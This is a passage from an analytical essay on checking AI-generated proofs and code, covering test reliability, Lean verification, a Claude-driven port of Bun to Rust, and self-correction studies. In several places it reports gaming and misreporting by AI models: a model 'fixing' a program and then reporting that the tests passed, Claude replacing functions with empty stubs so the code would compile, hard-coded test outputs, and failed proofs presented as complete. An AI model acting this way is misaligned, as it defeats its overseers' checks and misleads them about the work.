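Iyengar reports that tests accept a larger share of the wrong programs when a more capable model wrote them. This is compatible with the apparently opposite finding above, which concerns the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Suppose the tests accept every correct program. If a strong model is right 90 percent of the time and the tests accept 20 percent of its wrong programs, about 2 percent of its accepted programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 20 percent of the time and the tests accept 5 percent of its wrong programs,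 about 17 percent of its accepted programs are wrong.

Iyengar's result gives some support to Nazaryan's prediction about oversight, because it suggests that stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. But in this example, the strong model still leaves far fewer undetected mistakes.

More attempts can even make the results worse. Stroebl and colleagues gave a system one point for submitting a correct program and subtracted up to eight points for submitting a wrong one that had passed the tests. Even when they treated computation as free, the best number of attempts was often under ten, and for some weak models it was zero. If the penalty for a wrong program is four points, submitting a program that passes the tests raises the expected score only if the program is more than 80 percent likely to be correct. The first few attempts mostly solve the easy problems, where passing programs meet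 this threshold. Later attempts go to problems that the model rarely solves, where a larger share of passing programs are wrong.

These experiments used models from 2024 and earlier, and a newer model would solve most of the tasks on the first attempt, but the same arithmetic applies to newer models on harder tasks. A team can measure its own checker on a small sample of problems with known answers before relying on it. Iyengar used such samples to decide how to divide a fixed budget between attempts and checks, and came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible division on seven benchmarks. Every fixed rule tested, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points on at least one benchmark.

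### What a proof program certifies

Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Its core, called the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms by fixed rules. If the kernel works correctly, f is zero for proofs of a given formal statement, whether a monkey or a famous mathematician typed them.

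Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its writer intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that a program sorts lists correctly, and writes the requirement as "the output is in order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because the writer forgot to add that the output must contain the same items as the input. A formula copied from a textbook may also have a different meaning in Lean, because Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for non-negative whole numbers.

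Generating many attempts makes this problem worse if the model also writes the formal statement. Suppose a model translates a hard conjecture correctly 95 percent of the time and turns it into an easy but different claim the other 5 percent. Suppose also that it proves the correct version once in 1,000 attempts and the easy version half the time. About 96 percent of the proofs Lean accepts will then be valid proofs of the wrong claim. A person can prevent this by writing the statement or reading it carefully before the search begins. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) recommends that a person check the question and the program check the answer.

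The January 2026 LessWrong post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes several other ways a valid proof can mislead, and compares formal verification to statistics, which can also be technically true but misleading.

Proofs about software are especially vulnerable because engineers usually have to translate the program into the proof system's language first, and the translation may differ from the original. A proof may also assume that the program eventually stops, which makes the proof nearly worthless if the program might run forever. According to the post, someone asked an early Gemini model to write tests for a deliberately faulty sorting program. The model corrected the program, tested the corrected version, and reported that the tests passed.

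The proof system itself can have weaknesses too. ACL2, an older system, has a setting that makes it trust outside code, which lets someone "prove" that 1 + 1 = 3. Agda's developers keep a list of bugs that let users prove a contradiction, which can then be used to prove anything. At the time of the post, the list had 9 open entries and 74 closed ones. A commenter added that Lean can run arbitrary code while it processes a file, but knew of no holes in the kernel. Lean's documentation now describes a checking tool designed to withstand deliberate cheating.

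Such bugs are a small concern compared with the error rates of ordinary tests, provided a mathematician reads the proof's statement and axioms. They matter more when a model gets a reward for every accepted proof, because training then favors any trick that gets past the checker.

### A proof that no experiment could replace

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 shows what this kind of checking can do. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ possible settings. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that no algorithm can do fundamentally better than trying them all, in the sense that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed constant c above zero.

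On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had found a faster algorithm. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives its running time as a modest factor times 2 to a power of order

n · log log n / √(log n)

The ratio of this exponent to n approaches zero as n grows, so for every positive c the exponent eventually falls below cn, which refutes the hypothesis.

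OpenAI also published a Lean proof. According to *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026), the Lean version has a slightly larger exponent, with log log n squared. This version also refutes the hypothesis, but Lean did not check the sharper bound in the paper.

Someone still had to read the formal statement. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien did so within a day and found, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that it correctly states the intended result with the weaker bound. Reading a statement takes far less work than reading a full proof, so a person can do this part of the check even when a machine has written everything else.

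Szeider also calculated that the algorithm behind the sharper bound in OpenAI's paper tries every setting unless the formula has at least 2 to the power 131,071 variables and clauses. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that the algorithm from a separate proof by Anthropic's model beats exhaustive search only above 10 to the power 10,000 variables. No computer could store a formula that large, so nobody could have confirmed either algorithm's advantage by running it, but a proof covers formulas of every size.

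Mathematicians also want to know why a result is true, and they can't learn that from a machine's acceptance of a proof. By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler, more readable proofs, and Computational Complexity recommends O'Donnell's to anyone who wants to understand the result.

With a checker this accurate, a model can fail most of the time and still be a good source of proofs. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that the AI had solved under 10 percent of the problems it was given. The failures used computing time, but they don't make the machine-checked proofs less certain. The claim that a producer needing outside selection is fundamentally unreliable is therefore true of the model alone, but wrong for formal mathematics if "reliable" describes the model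 and checker together.

### Porting Bun

Software has no equally strict checker for most purposes, but a large project from 2026 shows how much tests can do. Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Claude, up to about 64 at a time, translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days in May. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025, so he isn't a neutral source.

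The existing test suite made this possible. It was written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Linux, it contained over 60,000 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. The team did not skip or delete any tests, and Sumner confirmed by hand that they were running. He merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms.

The copies of Claude read the error messages and repaired the parts that failed, while other copies reviewed the changes, rather than making independent attempts until one passed. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Suppose a program has 1,000 parts and each attempt at a part has a 50% chance of success. The chance of getting every part right in one attempt is about 10⁻³⁰¹. If a checker identifies the failed parts and the model retries only those,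 it needs about 11 rounds on average. Dawkins's remark that monkeys could make progress by building on earlier successes applies here.

The new version passed every test, but by the time Sumner wrote about the project in July, users and developers had found 19 faults that the translation had introduced, all since fixed.

Most of these faults came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Zig always runs a certain kind of internal check, while Rust removes the corresponding check from the released version. One such check contained an instruction that the program needed, so the development version worked, but in the released version a feature that updates web pages during editing broke for some projects. In another case, Claude left a placeholder value in the code, which lowered the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Only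 a test with a huge number of file names would have exposed that. A third fault made Bun print the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr".

Nineteen known faults in about 780,000 lines of Rust is roughly one per 41,000 lines, though others may remain. The new version also fixes 128 bugs that were present in the last Zig release. Anthropic has shipped the Rust version inside its programming tool Claude Code since June. Willison (2026) independently supports this, having found the unreleased version number in his own copy. According to Sumner, hardly anyone noticed the change.

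The compiler was another checker. When it accepts ordinary Rust code, certain memory errors can't occur on any input, a guarantee that no number of tests could provide. About 4 percent of the new code is in sections marked "unsafe", where this guarantee doesn't fully apply. The compiler also can't check whether the code does what its users want. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude at first replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner dealt with this by telling the reviewing copies to reject such workarounds. Diehl complains of a similar problem, in which models hard-code the expected output of a test.

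After the merge, the team added fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of partly random inputs and looks for crashes. Random input works well here because a crash is easy to recognize. The fuzzer has run Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, 100 billion times, leading to about 15 proposed fixes.

### Which tasks have good checkers

A translated program is unusually easy to check because the original defines the right behavior. Someone writing a new program has to decide what it should do and write tests for that, and a misunderstanding can end up in both the program and the tests.

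Tests can also reject correct solutions. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 percent of the SWE-bench Lite issues had tests whose results varied between runs on the same code. Of 122 programming contest problems they examined, 35 had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct, in some cases because the problem allowed several answers and the tests accepted only one.

| Task | Available checker | What the checker can miss |
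|---|---|---|
| Finding factors of a large number | Multiplying them | Nothing |
| Proving a formal statement | A proof program | A statement that doesn't match the question |
| Translating a program | The old program and its tests | Behavior that no test covers |
| Writing a new program | New tests | The same, plus misunderstandings of what users want |
| Answering a factual question | A trusted source | Errors in the source |
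| Giving legal advice or summarizing a report | A careful reader | Whatever the reader overlooks |

Exact checkers are rare outside mathematics. Stroebl and colleagues surveyed 20 papers that used a checker to select or improve a model's output. Eight of the checkers were exact, all of them proof programs. The others included software tests and language models acting as judges.

Developers can sometimes use an exact checker on more tasks by translating them into a form it can handle. Brown and colleagues suggest translating ordinary mathematical problems into Lean statements, which makes the quality of the translation crucial. Part of a tax calculation could similarly be written as a program. But nobody knows how to write a formal statement that is true exactly when a summary is fair or legal advice is sound, so a person or a model has to judge such work.

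## Whether a model can check its own work

When no exact checker exists, the cheapest way to check a model's output is usually to use the model itself. A self-check is done by the model that wrote the output or by a copy of it. An external check, such as a software test, a proof-checking program or a review by a knowledgeable person, does not rely on that model's judgment. A model from another company is a less clear case, because it evaluates the output separately but has probably learned from much of the same text. The fourth premise of the typing-monkey argument is that the process cannot tell its good outputs from its bad ones, which implies that self-checks are worthless.

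The claim that a model "needs an external check" could also refer to either training or use. A pupil may learn long division from a book with the answers in the back and later divide correctly without the book. Similarly, a developer can use a checker during training, and the finished model may answer well without one. Evidence that a model needed a checker during training therefore doesn't settle whether its users need one now. The monkeys can't learn from a checker in this way, because their typing doesn't change when a reader rejects a page.

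### Early attempts at self-correction

The early evidence supported the critics. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested two OpenAI models by asking them to answer a question, review the answer for problems, and then improve it. The models got no hint about whether the first answer was right. The questions included the GSM8K math word problems and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

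| Model | Test | First answer right (%) | After one review (%) | After two reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

When GPT-3.5 reviewed its answers to the word problems, it changed 7.6 percent of them from wrong to right and 8.8 percent from right to wrong. The instructions probably contributed to the sharp drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA, because asking a model to find problems with an answer implies that there are some.

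Earlier papers had reported that self-correction worked, but Huang and colleagues pointed out that several of them had used the known correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. With this external check, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the word problems rose from 75.9 to 84.3 percent. Huang and colleagues also had copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers. The debate scored about 83 percent, while a majority vote over the same number of independent answers scored 88 percent.

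Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on puzzles whose solutions are easy to check. One was to color the points of a network so that no two connected points share a color. Finding a coloring can be very hard, but checking one only requires comparing the two ends of each connection. GPT-4 solved 16 percent of the coloring puzzles in one attempt. When it criticized and revised its own colorings, it solved 2 percent, so it must have thrown away most of its right answers. When an ordinary program did the checking, the rate rose to nearly 40 percent. Rejecting a wrong coloring and asking GPT-4 to try again worked about as well as telling it what was wrong.

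Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, based a general design on results like these. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposes a system in which a language model suggests plans and outside checkers accept or reject them. The checkers must be sound, meaning that they never accept a wrong plan. The model can also help translate a problem into the form the checkers need. Kambhampati agrees with the critics that a model can't verify its own plans, but regards the combination of model and checker as trustworthy.

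Models that wrote out long working before answering did not at first do better on proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave 11 of these models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, and had experts grade the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25 percent of the points, and every other model earned less than 5 percent. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't. Models were also unreliable at grading the proofs, and inflated some scores as much as twentyfold.

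### How models learned to backtrack

Four months later, an OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Reinforcement learning on checked answers probably explains much of the difference between the self-correction experiments and results like this one.

Suppose a model makes a sign error while calculating the length of a side. In one attempt it gives a wrong answer. In another it gets a negative length, writes "wait", goes back, and reaches the right answer. The checker tests only the final answers, so training makes every token of the second attempt more probable, including the backtracking, without anyone having to label the backtracking as good. An attempt that abandons a right answer for a wrong one earns no reward, so the model also gets practice in when to leave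 an answer alone. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had not been trained this way when Huang and colleagues asked them to review their own work.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model R1-Zero had learned to recheck its steps and try other approaches without being given examples of how to reason. DeepSeek rewarded the model only for right answers and correct formatting. During training, the model's written reasoning grew much longer, and its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6 to 71 percent.

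Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues studied where a model's habit of checking its work comes from. They used the same reward-based training on two models of about 3 billion parameters, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, in a game where players use arithmetic to reach a target number. Qwen improved to about 60 percent accuracy and Llama to only about 30 percent. Qwen already checked its results and backtracked before the training, while Llama rarely did. After the researchers showed Llama examples of this behavior, it improved as much as Qwen, even when the examples ended in wrong answers. The reward seems to strengthen the habit only if a model already shows it occasionally.

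### Whether training adds abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models to solve new problems. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared the share of problems that models could solve at least once in a given number of attempts, before and after reinforcement learning. The models did better after the training when they had one attempt per problem, but the original models often caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had mostly made right answers more frequent and had not taught the models to solve new problems.

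An invented example shows how both can happen. Before training, a model solves problem A in 2 percent of attempts and problem B in 0.5 percent. Training raises A to 60 percent and lowers B to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model is far better. With 1,000 attempts at each, the untrained model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only A.

Other researchers objected that an untrained model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, especially when the answer is a small whole number and the model gets hundreds of guesses. When they counted only attempts with sound reasoning, the trained models kept their lead. A team at Nvidia found that longer training on more varied tasks let a model solve some puzzles that the original model failed on every attempt. All these experiments used fairly small open models, so they don't establish what the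 much longer training of leading models does.

Even the less flattering interpretation weakens the fourth premise. If an untrained model solves a problem once in 50 attempts, somebody has to find the right answer among 49 wrong ones. If training raises the rate to three in five, it has already done most of that sorting. The selection still came from outside the model, but the user doesn't have to repeat it.

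### Training a model to grade its own proofs

Checking only the final answer works poorly for proofs, since the question often gives the answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), another DeepSeek paper, describes a way to train self-checking directly. The developers first trained a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists its faults, and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. Experts graded the first batch of proofs used in this training. A verifier can give the right score while listing faults that don't exist, so the developers added a second check, which they call meta-verification, on whether the listed faults were real.

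They then trained a model to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. Left to itself, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found errors in them. The reward for a properly formatted response was therefore

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

A correct proof earns a reward of 1 if the model recognizes it as correct. A worthless proof earns nothing if the model calls it correct, but up to 0.24 if the model admits that the proof fails and describes the faults accurately. The model therefore does best by finding and fixing the faults before it finishes. Most benchmarks give no such credit for admitting errors, and Kalai and colleagues think this is why models keep guessing.

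As the proofs became harder to judge, the developers replaced the expert grades with the combined verdicts of many verifier runs, so the external check in training gradually changed from human to automatic. The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. For the Putnam, it wrote and graded many proofs of each problem and refined the most promising ones, with no outside reader to sort them.

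This is the best evidence against the claim that no model can select its own good outputs. But contest problems are a favorable case, because their solutions are short and models can train on thousands of older problems.

### The unit-distance proof

Research problems have neither advantage. The proof that prompted Wick's essay concerns a question that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1946: among n points in the plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2n. A rescaled grid gives slightly more, and Erdős conjectured that nothing could do much better. In May 2026, an OpenAI model proved the conjecture false. For some fixed δ greater than zero and infinitely many values of n, there are arrangements with at least

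n¹⁺ᵟ

pairs, which eventually exceeds what any grid can provide.

OpenAI (2026) describes the model as a general-purpose one that it was testing on a collection of Erdős problems. The model had no special training in mathematics and no added program to search through proof strategies. Its proof used advanced ideas from algebraic number theory, a field that few people had expected to be relevant. Outside mathematicians then checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining the argument. The original proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton showed that 0.014 works.

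The model supplied the construction and the argument. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) also credits it with a willingness to assume that Erdős was wrong and to keep applying known methods until one produced a counterexample. People chose the problems, confirmed the proof, sharpened it, and worked out what it meant for the field. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how this proof was identified among whatever else the model wrote about the collection. The case is therefore strong evidence of what a model can write, but little evidence of whether the model could have recognized the proof as correct.

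Announcements of successes also leave out the failures. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) quote a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao on this point and call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". They gave five AI models the same 68 open Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 per problem, no human guidance, and Lean as the checker. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3 percent), and the others solved none. Bloom had picked the problems for their interest and difficulty, so these rates are far below what the models would achieve on typical open questions.

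### Research questions without human help

A series of trials called First Proof measures how often models write correct proofs in ordinary language. Mathematicians contribute questions that they have answered in their own research but not yet published, so a model can't look up the solution. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released the first ten questions in February and commented on the best answers they had obtained from GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. They judged only two of the ten answers correct, one of which improved on the contributor's own solution.

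Most of the failed answers were presented as proofs. One relied on an unpublished note that did not contain the detailed proof attributed to it. Another credited the result to a paper that does not exist. Several solved an easier problem than the one in the question, and only some of them stated this. Models could sometimes recognize a failure, however. On a question about graphs, GPT-5.2 Pro replied that it could not answer and gave a correct partial result, while Gemini claimed a proof that ended in a vague sketch.

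OpenAI also ran an unreleased model on the ten questions and, after hearing from experts, considered at least five of its proofs likely to be correct. OpenAI had initially believed a sixth was correct, but withdrew that judgment after the official solutions came out. Staff had sometimes suggested strategies to retry and had picked the best of several attempts, so the result partly reflects human selection. Across all entrants, models solved at least six of the ten questions, but the Harvard Mathematics Department reports that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet and that it was hard to tell how much people had helped.

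The organizers therefore ran the later rounds themselves, allowed no human input, and had about 30 experts grade the answers without knowing which system had written them. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, June 2026) reported on 39 submissions from four systems. On seven of the ten problems, at least one system gave an answer that passed. OpenAI supplied instructions telling ChatGPT 5.5 Pro not to return until it had a complete proof, which left it little room to report that it hadn't found one.

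Referees in the October round scored correctness from −1 to 1, giving wrong answers negative marks so that a system with no good answer would do better to submit nothing. A submission needed 0.5 to count as correct. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, answering each question once, got seven of ten right. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the results of all five systems.

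| System | Main models used | Submitted | Correct | Not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with Claude and Gemini models | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Of 45 submissions, 22 were not correct, although every system could have avoided a penalty by not submitting an answer. Only Siege, which Anthropic supplied, withheld any answers. It withheld five of ten, and two of the five it submitted still failed. Nobody knows how many of the withheld five would have been correct, so it is unclear whether Siege withheld the right ones.

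Extra checking by machines may help models solve more problems. ProofCouncil is a harness, a program that calls models many times, splits a problem into steps, and checks the work. It solved two more problems than a single query to GPT-6 Astra, at a cost of $1,888 instead of $36. The improvement doesn't come from checking alone, because a harness also makes more attempts. A harness doesn't always improve results, either. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that MerLean, which also used GPT-6 Astra, did worse than the model on its own.

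Getting nine out of ten proofs right without human help is remarkable for questions at this level, but a mathematician who receives all ten still has to find the wrong one.

### Mistakes that the checker shares

A self-check fails most often when whatever caused the mistake also affects the check. Martin Hairer's question in the February round was about a probability measure from quantum field theory. In some runs, the model began with a false statement about this measure and correctly deduced a false answer from it. A copy of the model that relied on the same statement could check every line and find no error.

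The arithmetic of repeated checks depends on how common such errors are. Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers are wrong. Half of these are slips, which a fresh copy catches 90 percent of the time, and half are misconceptions, which it catches 10 percent of the time. A single check catches half of the errors overall. If every further check did the same, three checks would leave only 2.5 percent of the original answers wrong and undetected. In fact the first check removes nearly all the slips, and the later ones face mostly misconceptions:

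| Checks | Wrong answers left if checks were independent (%) | Wrong answers left in this example (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 7.3 |

Having another company's model check the work helps less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. In a 2025 study of several hundred language models, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of test results, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. This is consistent with Iyengar's tests, in which most of the judges often accepted the same wrong answers.

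Some failures of self-checking occur even when a model has the knowledge to correct the error. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) planted identical errors in a user's message and in the model's own earlier output. Fourteen open models without reasoning training failed, on average, to correct 64.5 percent of the errors in their own output that they could correct when the error came from the user. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap. The models could evidently detect the mistakes, but nothing in the text had prompted them to look for any. Reinforcement learning on checked answers makes models write such prompts for themselves, so it should reduce this kind of failure most.

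Another way to avoid the problem is to have a separate copy of the model check the work, seeing only the finished version. *Viva La Vida* (2026) documents a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro falsely claimed that it had resolved an open problem and that a known impossibility result was too weak. Another copy of Gemini, acting as verifier, rejected the proof and identified fatal flaws in its main step. A GPT model also rejected it. The request to the third verifier, Claude, failed with an error, but the system recorded the failure as a rejection, so the stored verdicts looked unanimous.

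### When checking is easier than producing

Self-checks should work best where judging an answer takes less skill than finding it. The coloring puzzles seem to fit that description, but GPT-4 failed to check its colorings. A short program can do this easily, whereas GPT-4 had to compare dozens of pairs without losing track. A current model can write and run such a program, so the computer makes the comparisons. The check is then largely external, although the model still has to write the right program.

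Checking a recalled fact may be no easier than producing it. A model that has the wrong birthday for someone can't find the error by thinking longer, because checking the date requires the same knowledge as producing it. The research on models' knowledge of their own limits shows that it may still notice that it is unsure, but it needs a source to find the right date.

Proofs in ordinary language fall in between. A reader needs only one bad step to reject a proof, and following an argument usually takes less ingenuity than inventing it. But a step may hide a false claim that takes research to refute. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes such a case from the February questions. Google's research agent Aletheia had produced two proofs, one valid and one with a well-hidden error. Aletheia repeatedly generates, verifies and corrects its work,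 according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). A checking agent built on GPT-5.4 had trouble with the error, because counterexamples to the false claim were scarce online and missing from the model's knowledge. Before testing whether the agent could find the flaw at all, the researchers removed a second argument and stated an assumption that experts in the field take for granted.

The way models write proofs makes checking harder. The referees in June repeatedly noticed that the AI solutions were meticulous in the routine parts and brief at the most difficult steps. Some solutions attributed a key claim to "standard arguments", and others cited papers that didn't contain the result. A checker that examines every line equally will spend most of its effort on lines that are almost certainly right.

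## Whether the need for checking is peculiar to language models

The last premise of the typing-monkey argument is that a producer is fundamentally unreliable if others must separate its good output from its bad. Defenders of language models reply that people's work needs checking too. Journals send papers to referees, pharmacists query prescriptions, and programmers read one another's code. By this rule, scientists, doctors and engineers would also be fundamentally unreliable, so the term would not distinguish models from people.

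### Errors in human work

Even in mathematics, people accept work they know to be imperfect. In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, Tanswell and Berg, two critics of model-written proofs, give the example of the classification of finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra. Its proof runs to thousands of pages by many authors, and even mathematicians who worked on it believe it contains many errors. They accept it because they expect experts to be able to fix the errors without substantial new mathematics. Tanswell and Berg also cite studies in which referees of mathematics papers often did not check correctness thoroughly. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, quoted in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, took up computer-checked mathematics because he worried that human proofs were "incomplete and incorrect".

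These examples don't provide an error rate, but a trial in Utah did measure how often human checkers disagree. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions there, and its physicians review the results. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the physicians agreed with 91 percent of the renewals the system recommended in the first five months. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, which raised the share approved by at least one physician to 97 percent. The second physician therefore agreed with the system's recommendation in about two thirds of the disputed cases. The sample was small, and because only disputed cases got a second review, the trial didn't measure how often a second physician would have queried a renewal that the first had approved.

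In some direct comparisons, models do better than people. DeepSeek's mathematics model beat the best human score on the Putnam contest. The best public models now have a 50 percent time horizon many times longer than that of the people METR timed, though the models were measured on a newer set of tasks. The translation of Bun fixed more known faults than it introduced, but that comparison favors the model because users had much longer to find faults in the old program.

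So the rule is false as a general statement. But the defenders' reply doesn't show that a model's work deserves as much trust as a person's. People's mistakes may be easier to catch, or rarer where they matter most, and the critics' better arguments are about such differences.

### A hundred papers a day

Kontorovich imagines an AI system that writes 100 mathematics papers a day, of which 99 are entirely correct and one contains a subtle error. He would not rely on it. To find the flawed paper he would have to read all 100, and checking a research paper may not be much easier than writing it, and he might still miss the error. He could not build on a theorem until he had checked it, and by then he might as well have worked out the mathematics himself. He holds that even 99.999 percent accuracy would not help, because any error rate above zero makes the tool unusable. But he would enthusiastically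 use a system that produced only ten papers a year, each with a formally verified proof, provided that he could read the formal statements.

The claim about accuracy is the weakest step. Suppose a new theorem depends on 100 of the system's papers, all unchecked. The chance that all of them are right is 37 percent if the system is 99 percent accurate, and 99.9 percent if it is 99.999 percent accurate. The more accurate system is more useful, even though a mathematician might still want certainty.

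Whether one might as well do the work oneself depends on the cost of checking. Suppose that checking a paper takes c hours, writing it takes w hours, and a share p of the papers is right. Someone who checks every paper and rewrites the wrong ones spends an average of

c + (1 − p)w

hours per paper. This is less than w whenever c is less than pw. At 99 percent accuracy, then, checking saves time unless it takes more than 99 percent as long as doing the work. At 20 percent accuracy, it has to take less than a fifth as long.

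Research proofs vary a great deal in how hard they are to check. Erdős's unit-distance conjecture stood for 80 years, and mathematicians checked the model's disproof in a tiny fraction of that time, but some of the solutions in the first round of First Proof were nearly impossible to vet. The formal proofs that Kontorovich would accept also used to take a lot of work. His own example, a proof that √2 is irrational, took 140 lines of Lean in 2025. A year later, OpenAI published a Lean proof along with its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the formal proofs he prefers are already practical for some results.

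Kontorovich anticipates the objection that 99 percent may be better than the published literature. He grants that mathematicians often find errors and gaps in papers, but argues that they learn to judge how far to trust a human author. They look at whether the writing is clear, whether the author uses techniques in standard ways and handles special cases properly, and whether the claims fit known results. Readers can recognize a brilliant proof by an unknown mathematician this way, as they did with Yitang Zhang's work on gaps between prime numbers. When a single source produces 100 papers a day, he argues, these signs no longer separate good papers from bad ones, and every paper deserves equal suspicion.

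Anyone who gives this answer can keep relying on the published literature, but must drop the claim that any error rate above zero makes a source unusable. The question then is whether readers can tell where errors are likely to be, which can be measured. Most of the signs on Kontorovich's list are in the text, so a reader can look for them in a model's paper too. The First Proof referees found a new sign in the AI solutions, which tended to be brief at the hardest steps.

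Kontorovich also says that he feels personally responsible for understanding the proof of any theorem he cites. A mathematician who follows that rule also has to check human papers before building on them, so for that mathematician the system differs from human mathematicians mainly in how much it produces.

### What an author believes

In a message that Kontorovich quotes, Buzzard gives a different reason for distrust. He thinks language models would readily hide gaps in an argument, and he feels less motivated to read a paper written by something that "believed that what they are writing is plausible" than one written by someone who believed it was true.

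An author's belief is useful evidence only if it tends to be correct. It often is, because a mathematician who believes a proof has usually spent weeks looking for errors in it and will be embarrassed if it fails. But Buzzard's worry about human proofs concerns authors who believed what they wrote. A model with only pretraining is indeed trained to predict what people would plausibly write, whereas reinforcement learning on checked answers rewards being right. Buzzard's description still fits the first round of First Proof, in which models presented most of their failed attempts as finished proofs.

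Mathematicians discussed the same question in *Discussion* (Buzzard, Rute and colleagues, 2025), a thread on a forum for users of Lean. Emily Riehl had proposed that AI-written proofs should have to pass formal verification, and she acknowledged that she was deliberately setting a higher standard than the one for people. Her reason concerns evidence rather than belief. A human proof has more evidence behind it than appears on the page, so its author can often supply a missing argument, and the theorem is often true even when the written proof contains a mistake.

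Timothy Chow at first objected to the double standard of checking proofs more strictly when a language model helped produce them. If a mathematical argument "has been properly vetted then its origin doesn't matter", he wrote, though he later wondered whether a double standard might help get mathematicians to adopt proof programs. He pointed out that people and computers already share the work in many proofs. He had sat on a committee that gave a prize to a paper whose proof relied on a Mathematica notebook, and he had to email an author for a crucial component before he could run it. He also warned that if admitting to the use of a language model meant months of work with a proof program, many people would lie about it. Jason Rute had met a doctoral student who was already hiding a model's help.

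Another participant, Eric Vergo, thought that models could eventually have the advantage in Riehl's sense, because a system can store every attempt a model makes, while a mathematician's failed attempts disappear when someone wipes the blackboard. Terence Tao agreed that such records had been valuable in his own work with Google's AlphaEvolve, and said they were sometimes more interesting than the final results.

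### Addition and quaddition

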